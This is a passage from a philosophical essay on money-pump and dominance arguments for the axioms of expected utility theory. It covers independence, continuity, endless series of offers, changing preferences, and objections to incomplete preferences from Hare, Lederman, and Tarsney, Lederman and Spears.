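For the last row, Gustafsson relies on his argument for completeness. Someone who isn't convinced by the Precaution Money Pump can therefore accept that preferences shouldn't reverse and still reject the theorem's version of independence. But they don't have to reject it, because the agents whose preferences Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok represent with a set of utility functions have gaps in their preferences and satisfy the full axiom.

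### Keeping the plan or redescribing the prizes

*On The Independence Axiom* defends Allais's preferences using a result that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choice at each node depends only on what it can still reach. The post points out that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation, because an agent can reject the second condition and keep to its plan.

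This is correct, and an agent that planned to refuse both offers would keep its $1M. But, like the dean's candidate and unlike the owner of the egg, it would have to turn down an option it strictly prefers (the gamble at node 2).

The post is also wrong to claim that an agent that predicts its later choices and plans around them is immune to money pumps. The agent in the tree pays because it correctly predicts its choice at node 2. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* also criticises Hammond's argument, but it then formulates a related argument in the style of a Dutch book, and Gustafsson cites the paper as a source for his pump.

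Another defence is that the table leaves out part of the outcome. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses a similar pair of lotteries and suggests that someone who wins nothing after a 99% chance of a prize may feel considerable frustration, much more than someone who was always likely to win nothing. If the frustration counts as part of the outcome, the $0 in L₂ is worse than the $0 in L₄, and a utility function over these fuller outcomes may fit both preferences. If it does, the person doesn't violate independence, and the pump doesn't work on them.

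Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children shows why such descriptions are sometimes right. The mother would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to Abbie or to Ben. Suppose Abbie wins the toss. If the mother cared only about who gets the treat and her preferences stayed the same, she would again prefer a toss to giving it to Abbie, and would pay for one toss after another. Instead, she gives Abbie the treat because Abbie won it fairly. Gustafsson concludes that Abbie getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes, so the mother's preferences are not a counterexample.

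### A fixed price for almost nothing

Continuity is harder to defend by arguing that agents who violate it can be exploited. An agent might prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. These preferences violate continuity, which requires some gamble between two bars and death to be better than one bar for certain.

Suppose this person has two candy bars and a one in a billion chance of sudden death, and a trader offers to remove the risk for a dollar. The person prefers having two safe bars and a dollar less to having one safe bar, and prefers one safe bar to two bars with any risk of death. By transitivity, they pay the dollar. They would pay the same dollar however small the risk was. Gustafsson calls this the Lexi-Pessimist Pump. In the reverse case, the Lexi-Optimist Pump, an agent prefers any chance of a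 wonderful prize to a lesser thing for certain, and so pays a fixed amount for a chance that the trader can make as small as he likes.

Neither case is quite a money pump, because the agent gets something for its payment. There is a one-in-a-billion chance that the dollar saves the person's life. Gustafsson therefore needs a new principle, under which a rational agent doesn't pay a fixed amount when the payment is arbitrarily unlikely to make any other difference to what the agent ends up with. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind the other pumps, but still finds it compelling. The argument also relies on completeness, transitivity and the full version of independence.

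Some agents that violate only continuity never suffer a sure loss, so an ordinary money pump can't exploit them. Gustafsson's example is an agent that follows stochastic leximin. It first compares two lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome, and prefers the lottery with the smaller chance. Only if these are equal does it compare the chances of the second worst, and so on. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* claims that "(almost)" all violations of the four axioms support the choice of a dominated plan, and stochastic leximin is an exception.

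The agent might also reply that death is infinitely worse than losing a candy bar, so a dollar is a fair price for any reduction in the risk. Gustafsson answers that it should then pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability, which seems fanatical. But he grants in a note that infinite differences in preference might justify this. His argument is then compelling only for agents without rationally permitted infinite differences, and the dispute over continuity is mostly about whether such differences are permitted. Hammond (2024) doesn't derive continuity from consistency over time either. He explains in *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees* that his justifications of expected utility in decision trees need it as an additional axiom.

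### An endless series of better offers

AK granted on LessWrong that an agent with a utility function is safe. The proof for finite trees, which works back from the end using the highest available number at each choice, extends to trees with chance events. At a chance node, the agent takes the average of the numbers on the branches, weighted by their probabilities. Raising the number on any branch raises the average, so an agent that does its best on every branch also does its best overall. A plan that leaves the agent poorer in every event has a lower expected utility than walking away, so the agent never follows it.

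This proof starts at the last node, but a series of offers may not have one. Suppose a trader offers an agent a dollar, then another, and so on without end, with each offer taking half as long as the one before. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has. But if it accepts every offer, it has to return all the money and pay a dollar of its own.

| Offers accepted | Result |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
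| n | $n |
| All | −$1 |

At every node, the agent would do better to accept one more offer and then stop than to stop immediately. An agent that accepts every offer for this reason loses a dollar, even though it simply prefers more money to less. If that loss counts as exploitation, the money-pump argument counts against everyone's preferences.

Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, the agent would know at the first node that accepting leads to −$1 and refusing leads to $0, so it ought to refuse, which contradicts the assumption. To show that rationality doesn't even permit accepting every offer, he adds a rule against choosing an option that might, through permitted choices, lead to an outcome worse than any the alternative might lead to. Accepting the first dollar would break this rule.

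Gustafsson can't recommend always ending such a series at the first opportunity, because the trader could begin by offering to go away for 50 cents, and an agent with that policy would pay. He tentatively suggests that the agent should act only on reasons it would still find compelling at later nodes. Such an agent refuses to pay the 50 cents because it can keep them, and then turns down the first dollar. It wouldn't stick to a plan to stop at $1 million, because nothing is special about that number, and it would have the same reason to continue then as before. It could refuse each offer with some small probability, which would make it certain to stop eventually, but when the time came, it might be tempted to randomize again instead of stopping.

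So the agent avoids the loss by forgoing a gain that could have been as large as it liked. An agent that could keep to a plan would collect its million and stop, but Gustafsson thinks that having made a plan is no reason to keep to it. He accepts that the agent forgoes a sure gain, but points out that this is unavoidable here, since wherever it stops, it could have had another dollar. In Petersen's terms, the agent can be unexploitable but not opportunistic. Gustafsson concludes that money-pump arguments should treat only exploitation, not forgone gains, as a sign of irrationality. Elga's argument against imprecise probabilities depends on a forgone gain of $5, so its defenders have to explain why forgoing a gain is irrational in that case but not in this one. One explanation is that Elga's agent could secure the $5 by accepting both bets, while the endless series has no best place to stop.

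Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) go further in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, arguing that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. According to Gustafsson, they hold that an agent that can't bind itself to a plan or influence its later choices must accept every offer and take the loss. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, says they defend this result by arguing that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule.

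Meacham thinks we should reject this defence because of what it implies in other debates, and it does seem to excuse too much. The dean's candidate pays $20 only because they can't bind themselves to refuse his later offers, and the agent with $1M pays for the same reason. If the defence works for the endless series, it works for both of them too. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* studies similar cases, where agents can be money-pumped even though their preferences have "no obvious defect of rationality". It treats these cases as a threat to money-pump arguments if appeals to binding and other proposed solutions fail.

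*Trust in Bayes* summarises another infinite case, Vann McGee's argument that someone can make a Dutch book against any expected utility maximiser whose utility function has no upper or lower limit. Limiting the function wouldn't protect an agent from the endless series of dollars, because the trader needs only an agent that prefers each further dollar, however slightly. Arntzenius and his co-authors think infinite Dutch books prove nothing, so they hold that unlimited utilities may be reasonable.

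### A utility function that changes between trades

The four axioms restrict an agent's preferences at a single time and don't require it to have the same preferences the next day. Suppose a collector who owns the egg prefers the album on Monday and the egg on Tuesday, in both cases by more than a dollar. On each day their preferences fit a utility function. They pay a dollar on Monday to swap the egg for the album and another dollar on Tuesday to swap it back, so they end up with the egg and $2 less. The trader has treated the Monday and Tuesday collectors much as he treated Rabinowicz's married couple.

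A collector who expected the change would refuse Monday's trade, but a trader can still exploit them. Suppose the collector owns the album on Monday and knows that the trader will come on Tuesday and offer to swap the egg for it at no charge. On Monday, the trader offers to cancel the visit for a dollar. The collector knows that if they refuse, they will accept the swap on Tuesday. On Monday they prefer the album less a dollar to the egg, so they pay. They could have kept the album for free by refusing both offers, and on both days they prefer that to keeping the album and losing a dollar.

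The payment works like the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast. Hammond notes that economists have usually treated his voyage past the Sirens as an example of changing tastes and the value of committing in advance. Gustafsson rules out such cases by assuming that agents keep the same preferences throughout a series of offers.

We can now state when a utility function does protect an agent that prefers having more money to having less:

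- The tree is finite.
- The agent keeps the same utility function from the first offer to the last.
- It changes its beliefs only by conditioning on what it learns.
- It knows the tree and takes its own later choices into account.

None of these conditions follows from the four axioms. The last is especially demanding, because most decisions are too complicated for anyone to list every later event. Hammond studies agents whose decision trees grow in ways they can't model in advance. Such an agent cuts the tree short and estimates the value of continuing along each unfinished branch, as some chess programs do with positions they can't analyse to the end. Hammond shows that, given continuity, a form of rational choice in such a tree still amounts to maximising expected utility. But a trader who knows what lies beyond the cut can profit from any estimates that are wrong.

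## Objections to incompleteness that need no exploiter

Every money pump needs a series of offers, and an agent with gaps in its preferences can often escape by remembering an earlier offer or keeping to a plan. Some philosophers object to these gaps with cases that have no exploiter and only a single choice between lotteries, where memory and planning can't help. They argue that an agent with gaps must reject one of two principles that both look obviously right.

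### Hare's two boxes

The best-known case comes from Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*. It concerns someone who, like the owner of the egg and the album, has a gap that a small improvement to either side doesn't close. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of the owner's sight, uses the result to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and then adds a dollar to the right-hand box:

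| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg (A) | Album (B) |
| Right box | Album plus a dollar (B+) | Egg plus a dollar (A+) |

In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, the prizes are vouchers for a ski vacation and a beach vacation.

The owner may take one box. The right box seems the obvious choice because it offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the left box, plus a dollar. But if the coin landed heads, the right box holds the album and a dollar, which the owner doesn't prefer to the egg in the left box. If it landed tails, the right box holds the egg and a dollar, which they don't prefer to the album in the left box. So they know, without seeing how the coin landed, that they don't prefer the contents of the right box to those of the left.

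Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, state the principle behind each line of thought:

- **Stochastic dominance.** An agent must prefer gamble G to gamble H if, for every possible outcome X, G is at least as likely as H to yield something at least as good as X, and for some X it is more likely to.
- **Statewise maximality.** If an agent may rationally lack a preference for G's outcome over H's in every state of the world, it may also lack a preference for G over H.

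When preferences are complete, these principles can't conflict. If G's outcome is never preferred to H's, then H's is always at least as good, so G can't have the better chances. Since the principles conflict only when preferences have gaps, someone who finds both compelling could conclude that gaps are irrational.

A defender of preferential gaps who gives up stochastic dominance can say that the agent may pass up the dollar. The agent then also has a gap between the two boxes, and a dollar doesn't close it. A trader could try to get the agent to swap the right box for the left, and then the left for the right box without its dollar. This is the single-souring tree again, so the agent's preferences permit the loss but don't compel it.

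Giving up statewise maximality seems a smaller concession. Miriam Schoenfield and others have defended the principle, partly on the grounds that an agent may defer to what it would think if it could see inside the boxes. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a simpler case. Suppose both boxes hold an egg and the coin decides which box gets the dollar. The owner knows that they would prefer one box to the other if they looked, but they should be indifferent until they look. So knowing how they would compare the boxes with full information doesn't always determine how they should compare them now.

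Francis and Gustafsson also offer a proof that the owner should take the dollar. Suppose a brick is worse than the egg and the album in every respect the owner cares about. They assume that the owner doesn't mind which side of a fair coin brings the egg and which brings the brick, and likewise for the album and the brick. Now take four gambles on three equally likely events:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
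|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Egg | Album | Brick |
| G₂ | Brick | Album | Egg |
| G₃ | Album | Brick | Egg |
| G₄ | Album | Egg | Brick |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap of the brick with the egg or the album. Under the sure-thing principle, a relative of independence, the owner can ignore the event in which two gambles give the same result. The owner is therefore indifferent at each step and, by transitivity, between G₁ and G₄. But these two gambles differ only by a swap of the egg and the album, so the owner doesn't mind which side of the coin brings which item. Without the dollar, they would be indifferent between the boxes, and the dollar makes the right box better.

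Someone who accepts Allais's preferences will reject the sure-thing principle, but most defenders of gaps don't need to. The two boxes give the same results as the owner's two policies for rain and dry weather, so an owner who follows the Caprice Rule again takes the extra dollar. Hare's case therefore gives defenders of gaps little reason to fill the gap between the egg and the album. They only have to accept that they can prefer one lottery to another without preferring the prize it will actually give them to the prize the other would. *Hard Choices Made Harder* builds on the case to argue that no decision theory for agents with gaps can satisfy a few plausible constraints at once.

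### Negative dominance

A weaker principle than statewise maximality causes more trouble. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, states it as follows:

**Negative dominance.** If f ≻ g, then some possible outcome of f is strictly preferred to some possible outcome of g.

An owner who takes Hare's dollar satisfies this principle, because the right box might hold A+, the left box might hold A, and A+ ≻ A. The principle is almost trivial for an agent with complete preferences, since it forbids preferring f to g only when g's worst outcome is at least as good as f's best.

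Lederman's example is a consumer who always wants more apples and more oranges, but can't rank making no trade against either gaining four apples for two oranges or gaining four oranges for two apples. Someone offers to toss a coin to decide which of the two trades the consumer makes. On average, the consumer would gain an apple and an orange, which they would certainly like. But they prefer neither trade to what they have, so by negative dominance they can't prefer the coin toss to making no trade.

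This may only mean that averages are a poor guide. Lederman points out that a toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average, and the consumer might reasonably want that toss but not the first. He therefore looks for a conflict with independence, using averages only for lotteries in which the quantity of just one fruit varies. The consumer is indifferent between any such lottery and its average. His version of independence also covers ties, so mixing the same thing into two lotteries that tie leaves them tied. In the proof, all the outcomes listed for a lottery are equally likely:

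| Step | What the consumer's preferences must be | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {(4, 0), (−4, 0)} ∼ (0, 0) and {(0, 4), (0, −4)} ∼ (0, 0) | Only one fruit varies |
| 2 | {(4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4)} ∼ (0, 0) | Independence |
| 3 | {(4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4)} ≻ (0, 0) | Two outcomes now include more fruit; independence |
| 4 | {(−4, 4), (0, 4)} ∼ (−2, 4) and {(4, 0), (4, −4)} ∼ (4, −2) | Only one fruit varies |
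| 5 | {(−2, 4), (4, −2)} ≻ (0, 0) | Steps 3 and 4; independence |

In step 5, the consumer must prefer a coin toss between the two trades to making no trade, even though they prefer neither trade to making none. This violates negative dominance.

The owner of the egg, who evaluates options with more than one utility function, already has a preference of this kind. They can't rank the silver clock against the egg or the album, but they prefer a coin toss between the egg and the album to the clock.

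### How wide the gaps must be, and what else can go

Lederman's proof works only if the gaps are fairly wide. If an apple were always worth at least half an orange to the consumer, getting four apples for two oranges would be at least as good as no trade. If an apple were never worth more than two oranges, getting four oranges for two apples would be too. So the consumer must value an apple at less than half an orange by some standard, and at more than two oranges by another.

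The same steps work only if the top of the range of exchange rates is more than four times the bottom, whatever quantities we use. Lederman's claim that they work for any range, however narrow, is therefore not quite right. They fail even for his own illustration, a range from a half to two, because the top is exactly four times the bottom. A longer proof of the same kind covers narrower ranges, but it uses lotteries over far more fruit, so the consumer has to keep valuing apples and oranges in the same way when the stakes are much larger.

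A defender of gaps might try to reject one of the proof's other assumptions. Rejecting the assumption about averages is not enough, even though people often avoid risk or care less about a tenth apple than about a first, because Lederman shows that much weaker assumptions will do. Roughly, these require that every lottery over a single fruit ties with some definite quantity of that fruit between its best and worst outcomes, and that every quantity in between ties with some such lottery.

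The defender could also hold that gaps run in only one direction, so that the consumer can't rank some trades of oranges for apples but can rank every trade of apples for oranges. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have a theory in which the options that the agent can't rank against a given one don't lie in both directions from it. Lederman objects that this restriction is odd, because someone who can be unsure how many apples make up for a lost orange can presumably also be unsure how many oranges make up for a lost apple.

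He himself rejects independence. He describes a theory that keeps gaps, negative dominance and stochastic dominance, and proves that it is consistent. Under this theory, the consumer prefers the lottery in step 3 to making no trade but doesn't prefer the one in step 5, even though each half of the step 3 lottery ties with the matching half of the step 5 lottery. The Independence Money Pump doesn't obviously work against this consumer, because mixing can turn their preference into a gap instead of reversing it, and Gustafsson's argument against this possibility assumes completeness.

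However, the consumer may forgo a lot of fruit. Suppose someone offers the coin toss a hundred times. If the consumer considers each toss on its own and refuses because they prefer neither trade, they pass up an average gain of a hundred apples and a hundred oranges. If they accept every toss, they will almost certainly end up with more of both, because this happens whenever the coin lands heads between 34 and 66 times. Negative dominance doesn't forbid accepting the whole series, because they prefer many of its outcomes to making no trade. So, as with Elga's two bets, the consumer has to consider the choices together to avoid missing a gain, and if they don't, they miss it without anyone taking anything from them.

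### Two people and a coin

Negative dominance also conflicts with a principle about what is good for several people. In *Share the Sugar* (2024), later revised as *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use this conflict to argue that any two lives can be compared. Their argument is about which lives and outcomes are better, not which an agent prefers. They call two things incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

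Their example is Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Neither life seems better for her, and an extra $1,000 in salary wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose a fair coin will determine both her life and that of another person, whom we can call Paul:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Patricia is an artist, Paul a banker | Patricia is a banker, Paul an artist |
| Second lottery | Both are artists, and Patricia earns $1,000 more | Both are bankers |

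The argument has five premises:

- **Negative dominance.** One lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
- **Personal Good.** If everyone has the same chance of existing under two lotteries, and one lottery gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, it is the better lottery. Stochastic dominance determines whose prospects are better.
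- **Incomparability Transmission.** If two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two lives are incomparable for that person, then the outcomes are incomparable.
- **Small Improvements.** If an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make one person's life in it slightly better, or slightly worse, and leave it incomparable with both.
- **Richness.** Lotteries like the two in the table exist and can be ranked.

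Each person has an even chance of each career under either lottery. The only difference in their prospects is that Patricia earns $1,000 more as an artist under the second lottery. Personal Good therefore implies that the second lottery is better.

Having two artists differs from having one artist and one banker in only one person's life, so the two outcomes are incomparable. By Small Improvements, they can remain incomparable when Patricia earns slightly more. Having two bankers is also incomparable with having one of each. No outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, so by negative dominance the second lottery isn't better. This contradicts Personal Good, and Tarsney and colleagues conclude that the two lives aren't incomparable.

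This argument works even when the gaps are narrow, unlike Lederman's proof about fruit. If $1,000 is enough to make the artist's life better, we can use a dollar or a cent instead. Incomparability, like a preferential gap, always survives some small change. *Small Improvements* adds only that the change can be to one person's life, and that a single change can leave two comparisons open.

The argument also applies beyond careers. If we replace the banker's life with not existing, it counts against the view that adding a person with a certain kind of life makes an outcome neither better nor worse nor equally good. If we replace Patricia and Paul with two groups, it counts against incomparability between ways of distributing welfare, such as a tradeoff between a higher total and greater equality. For the group case, the authors assume that swapping one distribution for the other within a group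 makes outcomes incomparable, whatever happens to everyone else. They admit that some defenders of incomparability may not accept this assumption, but think it would be hard to avoid every case with the same structure.

This bears on AK's original example, which compared whole worlds, if AK's preferences are supposed to follow what is better for the people in them. It doesn't directly affect the owner of the egg, who has no preference between two objects but doesn't have to claim that neither would be better for anyone.

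### Which premise to reject

Some people have independent reasons to reject Personal Good. Egalitarians may prefer a coin toss that gives both people 1 or both people 0 to one that gives one person slightly more than 1 and the other 0, even though each person's prospects are better under the second. But that objection doesn't help much with Patricia and Paul, because the second lottery leaves them with nearly equal lives. Tarsney and colleagues can deal with the remaining $1,000 of inequality by making the first lottery slightly worse instead, given a slightly stronger version of Small Improvements. The philosopher Ralf Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, would still give up Personal Good. One reason to do so is that people benefit from how their lives actually go, and perhaps not from how they might have gone.

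Tarsney and colleagues think defenders of incomparability would do better to reject negative dominance, and Francis and Gustafsson give a counterexample to it. Someone can take a job paying $160,000 with 35 days of vacation, or toss a coin for either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. If they value money and vacation days linearly, they will presumably prefer the first job, which is better than the average in both respects, even if they don't prefer it to either of the other packages. Negative dominance forbids this preference because it depends only on how whole packages compare, not on the reasons for and against each one, which together clearly favor the first job.

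A defender can also replace negative dominance with a weaker principle. Tarsney and colleagues suggest that one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second, though it need not be the same outcome each time. If an artist's life is at least as good as a banker's, then two artists, one of them with an extra $1,000, are better than one of each. If a banker's life is better, then two bankers are better than one of each. The principle therefore allows the second lottery to be better. The same is true of the fruit, because an apple is worth more than half an orange, which makes the first trade worthwhile, or less than two oranges, which makes the second worthwhile.

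This seems a small concession for an agent that already uses several utility functions, since it lets the agent keep its gaps and independence. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) applies that framework to population ethics and shows that the framework, together with a principle similar to Personal Good and some basic axioms, leads to a generalised form of utilitarianism. The concession is larger for anyone who refused to be bound by Hare's dollar. Their position requires a statewise version of negative dominance, which implies the ordinary version, so they can't give up the ordinary version and keep the statewise one.

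Negative dominance and Personal Good can also conflict without any gaps, if there is no limit on how many people might exist. Suppose the possible people are divided into groups of one, two, four, and so on. A random process goes through the groups in order, with a one in three chance of stopping at each group it reaches. Everyone in the group where it stops has a life worth −1, everyone in earlier groups has a life worth 1, and nobody in later groups exists. Anyone who exists has a two in three chance of a good life. But the total is −1 wherever the process stops. If it stops at the third group, for example, three people have good lives and four have bad ones.

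Reversing all the values makes everyone's prospects worse, but the total is then always 1. Personal Good implies that the original lottery is better than the reversed one. If outcomes with higher totals are better, negative dominance implies that it can't be. So at least one of the two principles fails in such cases even if every outcome has an exact value, which makes it easier to accept giving up that principle when outcomes are incomparable.

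Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge another reason to doubt their argument. It seems backwards for principles about lotteries to determine whether an artist's life is better than a banker's. We might expect to settle how good the lives are first, then look for principles about lotteries that fit the answer.
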